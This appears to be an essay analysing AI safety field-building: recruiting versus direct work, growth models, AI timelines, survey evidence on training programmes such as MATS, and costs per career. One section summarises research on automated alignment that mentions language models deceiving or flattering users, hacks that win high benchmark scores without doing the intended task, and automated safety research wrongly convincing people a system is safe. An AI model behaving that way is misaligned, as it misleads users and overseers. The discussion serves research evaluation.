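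In AI safety, most people who pass through the training programmes seem to head for direct work. 80,000 Hours reports that even in Kairos's fellowship for organisers of university groups, most participants so far have gone on to pursue research. This doesn't show that the research is any good, and a chain of successful recruiting can just as easily end in useless work.

Wildeford proposed giving plans more scrutiny the further they are from direct impact. He also wanted more effective altruists to have a stake in direct work, and planned to split his own donations equally between meta projects and GiveWell's top charities, though he admitted he didn't know whether 50% was right. One commenter replied that everyone agrees recruiting must stop at some point, and that the question is how to divide effort now. An equal split doesn't answer that question, but it protects against the errors above,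 because some of the money does good even if every estimate of leverage is wrong. Good direct work can also attract people. Wildeford noted that GiveWell had done little marketing, but the quality of its research had brought in many donors, including a large foundation.

### Managers, mentors and grantmakers

The same formula works for people who help others do more, if Δ*p* becomes the proportional increase in each person's output. A manager who makes eight researchers 20% more productive adds 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 researchers' worth of work each year. If she was about as good a researcher as they are, she should manage. If she was twice as good, she would add 2 researchers' worth by doing research herself, so she should go back to it unless she can raise their output by more than 25%. As with any job, the increase should be measured against what they would have produced under the manager they would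 otherwise have had.

Mentoring takes less time. Someone who gives it a tenth of her time for three months spends one fortieth of a year. If her four students are half as effective as she is, and each does 5% more work over the next two years because of her, their extra work is equivalent to 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 years of her own, eight times what she spent.

Grantmakers can do a lot of good by improving how large sums are spent. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, or nearly $14 million per person. A grantmaker can't claim all the good that money does, because the funder would have spent it on something. But if her judgement makes $14 million do 5% more good, that is worth $700,000 a year, about the cost of three or four researchers at $200,000 each. If the improvement is only 1%, it is worth $140,000, and she might do more good as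 a researcher. Bergal used to split her time between technical research grants and capacity-building grants. She moved to capacity-building full time because she thought the capacity-building team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times, although she thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved since 2021.

Some people who do direct work share her enthusiasm. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal it was very unclear whether Redwood's approach or MATS's had done more to increase technical safety research, but that MATS looked "at the very least competitive". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks researchers should spend more of their time on capacity-building while continuing their research. Carey's experience supports this, since a researcher who spends a few weeks a year on it can start with the people who are easiest to help and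 stop when the returns fall.

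## How growth limits and short timelines change the comparison

In the recruiting examples so far, each recruit does between five and forty years of useful work. The true figure could be much lower. Some recruits only take places that other people would soon have filled. Others may have barely finished training when transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arrives. Estimates of when that will happen, known in the field as timelines, therefore matter a great deal to anyone choosing between recruiting and direct work.

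### When a movement stops growing

Brian Tomasik and Ryan Carey both object to Wage's haste consideration because no movement doubles forever. They read it as implying that if a movement doubles every year, starting it a year sooner permanently doubles its membership. But growth eventually slows once a movement has reached most of the people who might join, so membership follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

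Tomasik gives an example about wealth that applies equally well to the size of a movement. Wealth starts at 1, grows to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for the remaining 15 years. The yearly figures add up to 884. Starting a year sooner removes the 1 at the beginning and adds another 50 at the end, which raises the total to 933. That is a gain of 5.5%, although someone who saw only the first five years would have expected close to 100%.

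He also applies the haste argument to the past. If a movement was growing by 50% a year in the 1970s, the argument implies that a year of work in 1975 was worth 58 years of work in 1985 and almost 192,000 in 2005. Tomasik doesn't believe that one ordinary activist of his parents' generation mattered as much as nearly 200,000 of his own. Even the S-curve may overstate the value of starting early, because most movements eventually shrink and an early start may only bring the peak forward.

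In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey estimated that effective altruism's growth slowed from over 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% a year between 2018 and 2020, and said he had seen similar patterns in AI safety. But the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that engagement with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the non-technical part of AI safety has grown by about 30% a year, with an acceleration around 2023. These records are too short to show when growth in effective altruism or AI safety will level off.

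Tomasik's 5.5% figure also depends on the long plateau at the end of his series. The gain from an early start is much larger if the series stops sooner, as it might if AI transforms the world while the movement is still growing.

| Series stops after | Total | Total with a one-year head start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 28 | 51 | 82% |
| 8 years | 134 | 183 | 37% |
| 12 years | 334 | 383 | 15% |
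| 23 years | 884 | 933 | 5.5% |

Tomasik accepts this, and thinks the simple haste argument may be roughly right if human-level AI comes soon and growth hasn't levelled off by then. In that case, recruiting now is better than recruiting later, but not necessarily better than direct work, because a near deadline also leaves recruits less time to make up for the effort spent finding them.

### What one more member is worth

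Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, works out how much direct work one recruit adds to a movement that will reach the same final size anyway. He assumes that extra recruits move the whole growth curve slightly earlier. If it moves by a day, everyone who was ever going to join from now on joins a day sooner and does one extra day of work. So the total gain is:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth comes forward

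His example is a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day. The 90,000 people still to join each do one more day of work, which comes to about 250 years. Each of the ten recruits is therefore worth about 25 years of direct work.

If the movement will level off at 20,000 people, each recruit is worth only about 2.5 years of work, less than a full career, because the movement would have reached that size without them. If it will grow to 10 million, each recruit is worth roughly 2,500 years, because they cause millions of others to join sooner.

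The answer depends mostly on the final size, which nobody knows. If there is a 90% chance of a plateau at 20,000 and a 10% chance of one at 10 million, a recruit is worth about 250 years on average, even though the most likely value is 2.5. Cotton-Barratt's guesses for effective altruism ranged from 50,000 to 50 million members. He used them to value a new member at around $300,000 of direct work, though he described the inputs as "basically pulled out of my head".

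The same reasoning works with a deadline. If AI transforms the world in five years, only the people who would have joined by then count. Suppose the movement of 10,000 keeps gaining 10 people a day, so that 18,250 more would join. One recruit brings each of their arrivals forward by a tenth of a day, which adds 1,825 days of work, or five years. This is the same amount the recruit would do personally in that time. If the movement instead keeps growing by 0.1% a day, about 52,000 people would join, and one recruit adds 14 years of work. So recruits can still be worth more than their own labour when time is short, but only if they speed up everyone else's arrival.

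### Where the formula misleads

Cotton-Barratt warns that an extra member has a much smaller long-term effect if outside events, such as the spread of a new technology, drive the growth. This may be the case in AI safety. Some of the people now entering the field surely come because they have used AI systems or read about them in the news, and would have come regardless of who else had joined.

He also warns against counting people who were about to join anyway. A campaign that gets ten people who have almost joined to fill in a form makes the movement look bigger, but leaves fewer people on the verge of joining. He would discount such gains by up to a factor of ten unless someone also brings new people into the earlier stages. A fellowship for people who have already decided to work on AI safety has this problem if nobody is running introductory courses.

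Recruiting can also lower a movement's final size. In another of his examples, a movement of 10,000 is heading for a plateau of a million, and a controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once but put off 1% of those who might ever join. The stunt looks worthwhile at the current size, where 1% is only 100 people, but at the plateau 1% is 10,000. Over the 20 years after growth stops, the stunt would prevent more than twice as much direct work as it creates.

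In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt said he had left out an important drawback of growth. People in a larger movement spend more time communicating and coordinating, and extra work within an area brings diminishing returns. Doubling a movement's size might therefore produce much less than double the value. For some problems, he thought the ideal might be a fairly small community that included as many as possible of the people best placed to help, and few others.

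Suppose the value of a movement's work grows with the square root of its size, so that four times as many members do twice as much good. In the case with a plateau of 100,000, one recruit is then worth about 12 years of an extra person's direct work today, down from 25. Diminishing returns also make it matter more who joins. Finding one of the few people exceptionally suited to the problem may do more good than recruiting a large number of others.

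Direct work can itself attract people. Cotton-Barratt thought global poverty charities had plenty of proven programmes to point to, but that a lack of credible direct work was holding back interest in existential risk. He therefore saw research that clearly helped as one of the best ways to recruit. He thought it was probably more important to choose work that showed progress was possible than work with the largest immediate effect.

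He had a good case in 2015, when very few people worked on AI safety and many academics doubted there was anything useful to do. His case is weaker now that the field has hundreds of researchers, because one more good paper does little to prove that useful work is possible. It may still hold for the newer problems that 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people work on.

### Which work to do early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risk depends on when someone does it.

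One effect that favours waiting is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Tomasik similarly reports that after years of study, his estimates of how much good different projects do still changed by factors of up to 100, and that some might even change from positive to negative.

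Four other effects favour starting early:

- Course setting is working out what to aim for. If a movement is building up the wrong kind of expertise, it loses less by finding out early.
- Self-improvement includes education, better management and political influence. A skill learned at 22 is useful for longer than one learned at 50.
- Growth means using work now to get more work later, through investment, fundraising or recruiting. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
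- Serial depth matters when each stage of a project has to wait for the one before. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was least sure about this effect, since he didn't know how many years of research had to happen in sequence.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to later research, recruiting was worth more than 100 times as much as specific research in 2014. He made exceptions for early research that tested whether a risk was credible or attracted academics and donors.

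These conclusions rested on long timelines. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He expected the best career advice to change over the remaining 25 to 35 years, from movement building and course setting, to acquiring flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

Twelve years later, a curator on the EA Forum revived the essay and asked whether the movement should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and community. One commenter complained that talent and resources had been diverted from good "growth engines" several times in the past decade. But Ord's schedule implies that the balance should have moved towards direct work by now, even for people whose forecasts have hardly changed. Someone who expected transformative AI in 2040 had 26 years left in 2014 and has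 14 now. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem, because researchers can now experiment on capable systems that didn't exist when Ord was writing.

### A break-even test

A simple inequality, which is only an illustration, shows how quickly the case for recruiting weakens as the deadline approaches. Suppose you can spend the next year on direct work or on recruiting. Transformative AI arrives in *T* years, and nothing anyone does afterwards counts. Your recruits join at the end of the year and then need *L* years of training. Recruiting does more good if:

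recruits × relative quality × retention × (*T* − 1 − *L*) > 1

As in the earlier formula, people count only if they wouldn't have joined otherwise, and relative quality compares them with you. Retention is the share of the remaining time that they stay. The table gives the figure that the product of the first three terms has to exceed.

| Years left (*T*) | Six months' training | One year's training | Three years' training |
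|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | never pays |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If three years are left and training takes one, you would need more than one recruit who is as good as you and never leaves. If ten years are left, you break even with one recruit who is a quarter as good as you and stays for half the time.

The student in the previous section spent two years' worth of effort on a group that reached 60 people. On the hopeful assumption, she gained 0.9 recruits per year of effort, each half as effective as she was. If none of them leave and they all need a year of training, recruiting achieves more than doing the work herself as long as AI is more than 4.2 years away. On the pessimistic assumption, she gained only 0.3 recruits per year of effort, and the threshold rises to 8.7 years. Whether a group is good or mediocre therefore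 matters about as much as which of two respectable forecasts of AI's arrival is right.

The test leaves out recruits who go on to recruit others, and including them would favour recruiting. It also counts every year of work equally. Work done shortly before the deadline may be worth more, because researchers will know which systems they are dealing with, or less, because AI companies and governments need time to adopt what researchers find.

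### Can newcomers keep up?

*T* may also be shorter for some jobs than for others, since a researcher's useful career could end once AI systems do the same research better. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability. The commenter expected AI to outperform top experts by about 2028, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting.

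Others replied that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to contribute, especially with AI models helping them, and that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research. The first commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but still thought a newcomer who couldn't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors. They also thought an AI agent could soon replace anyone without enough background knowledge, even in the job of managing other AI agents.

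Another respondent said that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved, so most capacity-building looks good even if AI arrives very soon. They made a partial exception for work with high-school students, though someone else had seen even high-school students become useful within a year.

Both sides could be right, and the break-even test shows how much each point matters. If half of all recruits never contribute, the value of recruiting halves at every value of *T*. Cutting training from a year to six months helps a lot only when the deadline is close. With three years left, it raises the useful time per recruit from one year to 1.5, which makes up for half the loss. With ten years left, the increase is from eight years to 8.5, which makes up for very little. Quick starters may also be rarer than they seem, since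 people remember the students who were useful within months better than those who took three years or gave up.

One commenter expected AI safety to receive much more money soon, partly from donors connected with Anthropic, and argued that people would then be scarcer than money. This is a good reason to recruit early, provided the new donors want to fund work that newcomers can do.

### What automated research leaves for people

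Some evidence already exists about which research jobs AI systems can take over. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to fix one known fault in a language model, such as deceiving or flattering users, by repeatedly changing how that model was trained and keeping the changes that scored better on safety tests. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to come up with an idea. On average, the agents beat the best human ideas after six hours.

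The contest was uneven because the agents could test and revise their methods, while each human idea was a single attempt. Agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that didn't, which is more worrying for new researchers. On problems where a score measures progress, advice from fairly experienced people seems to have added little.

People appear to matter more when someone has to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied the creation of benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and found that humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents weren't good enough at locating hacks, which are ways for a system to get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The two papers are compatible because the agents in the first were given a target, and creating a benchmark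 involves choosing one.

Somebody also has to check the agents' work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, and human researchers have shared biases too. Producing more results doesn't cancel out shared errors, and according to the paper, the agents' errors will probably be harder to spot than errors in human research. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it suggests that experienced reviewers will become more valuable as agents produce more.

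Employers seem to expect something similar. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, organisations think that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to do technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. But the technical researchers they most want now are "iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda.

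Training programmes therefore face a difficult choice about whom to train, and it depends on timelines even more than the choice between recruiting and direct work does. Suppose a programme spends a year recruiting iterators and a year training them, but agents will do their work equally well four years from now. Each iterator then contributes for two years. If the programme instead spends a year recruiting someone and four years training them to set research agendas, and their judgement stays useful until ten years from now, that person contributes for five years. They contribute nothing, however, if transformative AI arrives within five years from now.

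### Several deadlines at once

Forecasts differ enough to change the answer. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* collects several. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast about AI, and Ege Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI. The last column applies the break-even test from 2026, assuming a year of training and AI that arrives exactly in the median year.

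| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Median year | Break-even figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 0.5 |
| Patel | AI that learns white-collar work on the job as well as people do | 2032 | 0.25 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the speed of scientific progress | 2038 | 0.1 |
| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | 0.06 |

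They are forecasting different events, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. Ord's main point is that a single year also hides how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that the event he is forecasting will have happened by then. He gives a 10% chance that it will happen within about a year and another 10% that it will take more than 25 years. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to 100. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely.

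For a recruiter, the spread of possible arrival dates matters more than the median. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as implying a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Suppose these arrivals are two, five, nine and at least eleven years from 2026. After a year of recruiting and a year of training, a recruit would have zero, three, seven or at least nine years of useful work. The average is about four years, twice what the median year suggests, which lowers the break-even figure from 0.5 to about 0.24. More than half of that average comes from the 24% chance of the latest arrival. Even someone with fairly short timelines can therefore have good reason to recruit.

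Ord makes the same calculation for writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its value. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord thought it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument. He says the same about doctorates, new research fields and training promising students.

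There is a second discount, which Ord thinks is sometimes larger. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work is worth more now. If a year of research today is worth three years in the 2030s, a recruit who works only in the 2030s has to do three times as much to justify the recruiter's time. Weighing both discounts, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it in about half of cases.

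He also asks people to imagine how different the world might be in 2035. Other companies could be in the lead, China might make better chips, and the public might want much stricter rules. Recruits can adapt to such changes more easily than a policy paper can, which is why Ord's 2014 essay favoured building general resources. But recruits may not want to adapt. Carey saw many effective altruists complain when the movement's leaders changed priorities. A course that teaches students how to judge new evidence should hold its value better than one that prepares them for a particular job at one company.

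Ord wants people to specialise rather than all plan for 2038, with some preparing for AI that arrives soon and others starting projects that need a decade. He thinks most governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early. But people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond preparing for that possibility and started planning as if it will happen, though he admits he can't see everything they are doing.

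The value of such a split depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, 100 people can each prepare for one or the other, and the good done in each case grows with the square root of the number who prepared for it. Dividing them equally does 41% more good than having them all prepare for early arrival. If preparing for early arrival matters three times as much, because the world is least ready for it, the best split is 90 for early and 10 for late, which does only 5% more good than having everyone prepare for early arrival. Ord's argument for keeping some people on long projects holds in both examples, but people who think early arrival is much more dangerous can accept his argument and still want nearly everyone to prepare for it.

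## Evidence that field-building changes careers

The multiplier argument depends on how much field-builders change the chance that other people will do the work. Nobody can observe what those people would have done otherwise, so field-builders mostly ask them. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, collected the largest published sets of answers in 2020 and 2023.

### Coefficient Giving's two surveys

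The 2020 survey was for people doing or interested in longtermist work, including AI safety, biosecurity and building up effective altruism itself. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* says its purpose was to make better grants. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, and Rose guesses that a typical respondent, who was paid $200, spent about three hours on it. The respondents were an unusual group, and Open Philanthropy found that 61% of them had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

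Respondents first listed what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then picked the top four. They could name anything, including a parent or an open-minded temperament. Between 45% and 50% of the 867 answers were clearly linked to effective altruism or related communities. Respondents then rated how much each of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and discussion groups had helped or hindered them.

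Among those 34, organisations got 60–70% of the credit, books and blogs 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. The highest scorers got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than a tenth of the total. Before the survey, the staff had thought a few efforts might have had more than 100 times as much impact as the rest. University groups received 65–75% of the credit that went to local groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%.

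In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal reports a 2023 survey of 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents named their top four influences without a list to choose from, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

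| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

These are impressive numbers for an open question, since respondents could have filled all four places with friends, teachers and books. But they mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when MATS was very new, which probably explains why only six people named it. The survey is much better evidence about university groups and 80,000 Hours than about the research fellowships that now receive large grants.

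### Who answered, and who was asking

Both surveys mostly left out people who had considered this work and rejected it, or who had started and then left. Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". Suppose a retreat persuades 12 guests to go into AI safety and puts off eight who would otherwise have gone into it, for a net gain of four people. A survey of people working in the field could find all 12 who credit the retreat, but none of the eight.

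Field-building organisations put forward some of the 2023 respondents, and these organisations know the people they have helped. Suppose 90% of the people they put forward would name a funded programme, compared with 30% of everyone else in the field. A sample with equal numbers of each would produce the 60% that Bergal reports. If the first group made up only a fifth of the field, the share across the whole field would be 42%. Bergal acknowledges that the sampling was ad hoc and says her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data.

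Having a funder ask the questions may also have affected the answers. In 2020, Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second among the influences when respondents used the list of 34, but only 13th or 15th when they answered without a list. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, because the survey wasn't anonymous and respondents may have been crediting Open Philanthropy for other organisations it funded. The list affected other answers too. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth left an organisation, author or group out of their own top four but, once they saw the list, ranked it above one they had included.

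The 2023 percentages come from the open question, which is probably the more trustworthy kind, but respondents knew who was asking and may have had funded programmes in mind.

### When an important influence makes little difference

80,000 Hours cites the 2023 survey to support its view that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without field-building. That may be true, but the survey can't establish it, because people can sincerely call a programme important even if they would have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, said that a grant and a fellowship were very important to his career. He thinks he would probably have entered the field eventually without them, but that they made him useful much sooner.

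Suppose 100 people work in AI safety and 60 of them name a programme among their main influences. Without it, each of the 60 would have had a 90% chance of entering the field six months later. The programme has therefore added about six people and brought forward the other 54. If everyone stays for ten years, it has added 6 × 10 + 54 × 0.5 = 87 years of work. Crediting it with the whole careers of all 60 would give 600 years. If each of them had only a 50% chance of entering without the programme, it would have added 30 × 10 + 30 × 0.5 = 315 years rather than 87, even though the survey answers could be identical.

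In self-reports, people can also underrate early influences that are easy to forget, such as a video or a talk. For example, someone may have forgotten the conversation that first made them take AI risk seriously, and credit the fellowship they joined two years later.

The 2020 questionnaire included a question about whether something else would have had a similar effect, but the published rankings are based only on how often people named an influence or how much they said it had helped. The surveys are good evidence that programmes feature in many successful careers, but a funder can't use them to work out whether those programmes enlarged the field by 5% or doubled it.

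### Where programme alumni end up

Programmes also follow up their own participants. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 fellowship, it had taken 446 fellows. It reported that about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another call for applications, MATS specifies that these percentages cover people who finished before 2025, so they leave out those who have had the least time to find a job.

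Christopher Clay got a similar result in an outside count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* He looked through more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS. His preliminary estimate was that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He also found that over 10% had done another fellowship afterward, which he thought was inefficient. A commenter replied that some people might need six months of support to change careers instead of three.

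MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. In an unsigned analysis, MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer. The placement figures are too inconsistent to use, because the share at AI safety organisations is 50–80% or more in the text but 83–100% in the table. The answers about how MATS helped are more informative. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

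Better skills add to the field no matter who gets the next job, but a stronger CV or a good reference may only help a fellow get a job ahead of someone almost as good.

An earlier survey, from 2024, covered the first four MATS programmes and received replies from 72 alumni, or 46% of those eligible. About 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing such work, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them were, about 90%. The later figure of 80% suggests that the true share was nearer the top of this range.

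Results soon after a programme tend to be lower. MATS found that 61% of fellows in the spring 2024 extension, which had 36 places, were working full time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

All these figures describe what alumni do now, so they need a baseline. MATS chooses people who already have good records and want to work on AI safety enough to apply. If 70% of them would have entered the field without it, a placement rate of 80% means MATS added only ten people for every 100 it trained.

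Of the people who took BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course, 123 (37%) later worked roughly full time on AI safety, including 18 who already did so when the course began. BlueDot compared the other 105 people's career plans from 2022 with their survey answers from 2024, and estimated that 20 of them would not have been working on AI safety without the course. It thought it had helped the remaining 85 find useful work sooner.

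The course therefore brought about 6% of its students into the field, or a sixth of the students who ended up there. The second figure is somewhat higher than the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for all of BlueDot's courses. Using plans from before the course was a good idea, because people's memories of what they intended tend to shift once they know how things turned out. But plans are also unreliable, because some people who didn't intend to work on AI safety in early 2022 would surely have changed their minds after ChatGPT came out that November, even without a course. The estimate was also made by BlueDot's own staff.

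80,000 Hours counts changes of career plan, but their effect also depends on when people would have made them without its advice. People have reported roughly 3,000 significant changes. If the advice brought each one forward by six months, it would have moved 1,500 years of work from one career to another. If it brought each forward by four years, the figure would be 12,000. The second estimate is eight times the first, and neither allows for people who didn't carry out their plans or would have done as much good in their old jobs.

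*Do AI safety talent programmes work* audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and ARENA (a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering). None of them has a comparison group or publishes a follow-up of the applicants it rejected. The evaluator was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

### Good work and lower risk

Someone can enter the field without doing good work, and even good work may not make a catastrophe less likely. There is less evidence that field-building leads to good work than that it brings people into the field, and less still that it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

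MATS says its fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. The citations show that other researchers notice the work, but a much-cited paper can still be irrelevant to catastrophic risk. In the 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which is a weak claim because "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. Only 8% thought that MATS had made the publication much better, and 10% said it had come out more than six months earlier as a result.

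The survey also missed most of what the fellows gave up. A former machine-learning engineer thought staying in the old job might have made them a better engineer, because the technical problems there were harder. Another fellow probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better.

No follow-up has measured whether the work lowered the risk from AI, and it is hard to see how one could. Open Philanthropy came closest in 2020, when it asked advisers to estimate how much good each respondent's career would do and gave more weight to the answers of respondents with higher estimates. Rose stresses how uncertain these estimates were, and says people who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher weights.

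OpenAI ranked much higher in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to rate OpenAI as having increased the good they would do. Anyone who thinks that working at OpenAI sped up dangerous technology would read the same answers as evidence of harm. The weighted results are only as reliable as the advisers' judgements about which jobs reduce risk.

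Tracking how former fellows' work is used could provide better evidence. If an AI company adopts a safety test that a former fellow designed, and the results lead it to delay a dangerous model, the fellow's work has probably had an effect beyond publication. Evaluators would still need to ask whether another researcher would have designed a similar test.

### What one more career costs

The estimated cost per career change depends at least as much on the assumed share of participants who would have changed careers anyway as on the programme's budget. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, or $2.7 million for every 100 fellows. The table below assumes that 80 of every 100 fellows end up in AI safety and varies how many would have done so without MATS.

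| Would have entered without MATS | Additional people | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $34,000 |
| 40 | 40 | $68,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $135,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $270,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $540,000 |

The first row is the cost divided by the number of placements, which is almost certainly too low because some fellows would have entered the field anyway. The real costs are also higher in every row, because MATS pays for housing, meals, travel and research managers, and about three quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months with full funding. But some of the money pays for research that fellows do during the programme, and the table leaves out the benefit of bringing people into the field sooner or making them better at the work.

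If adding one person to the field costs $135,000 and that person stays for five years, each additional year of work costs $27,000 on top of their salary. That would be cheap for a good researcher. At $540,000, each year would cost $108,000, and a funder might do better to spend the money on people already in the field.

Some of the stipend may be unnecessary. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. But these alumni had accepted the stipend, so their answers are weak evidence about people who could only apply because of it.

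Per student, courses cost much less and change fewer careers. BlueDot has raised $71 million and trained over 10,000 people, or about $7,100 per person if it has spent everything. If 6% of students enter the field because of a course, as BlueDot estimated for 2022, each additional career costs about $118,000. This figure is probably too high, since some of the money must be for future courses. But the 6% comes from one early cohort, and if the true rate were half that, the cost would double.

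These figures overlap so much that they can't show whether MATS or BlueDot is the better use of money. A comparison would also need to account for how useful the additional people are. Someone who has spent months with an experienced mentor may contribute far more in their first year than someone who has taken a 30-hour course, though many people do both.

### A study that could measure the difference

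The most convincing test of whether a programme changes careers would be a lottery among applicants it can't easily tell apart. MATS is well placed to run one. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship, and it made around 120 offers and put about 63 others on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). In its analysis of earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test that helped predict who got in didn't predict those ratings at all.

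MATS could accept its 80 strongest applicants as usual, then draw lots for the last 40 places among the next 80. Since its selectors can barely distinguish these people, it would lose very little by choosing at random. Researchers would then follow all 80 people in the lottery for several years. They could check jobs on public profiles, so they wouldn't have to rely on rejected applicants to answer surveys. To compare the quality of the work, they could ask experts to rate each person's best piece without knowing who had been a fellow.

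One cohort would be too small. If half of the people who lost the lottery entered AI safety anyway, a trial with 40 people in each group would be likely to detect an effect only if it were around 30 percentage points or more. Detecting a ten-point effect would take nearly 400 people in each group. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, so at 40 lottery places per cohort it would need a little over three years to enrol that many. Several fellowships working together could do it in one or two years.

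MATS could learn something sooner from its existing records by comparing the last people each mentor accepted with the first people that mentor turned down. The two groups should be similar, though less reliably so than in a lottery. The main difficulty is that rejected applicants often try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people who had applied before, about a quarter of the summer 2026 pool. Some people turned down in one round will therefore become fellows in a later one or join a different fellowship. Researchers should still count them as rejected, because removing them would leave a group that was less determined or less able. The comparison would then measure the effect of getting an offer now, which is smaller than the effect of having fellowships at all.

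Even a perfect lottery would not show whether the fellowship's winners displaced other applicants. Suppose 30 of the 40 winners get jobs in AI safety, but only 20 of the 40 losers do. The fellowship seems to have added ten people to the field. But if employers had a fixed number of vacancies, the winners may have taken jobs that losers or other applicants would have got, and the field would be no larger. Researchers could look for this by asking employers which posts they would otherwise have left empty.

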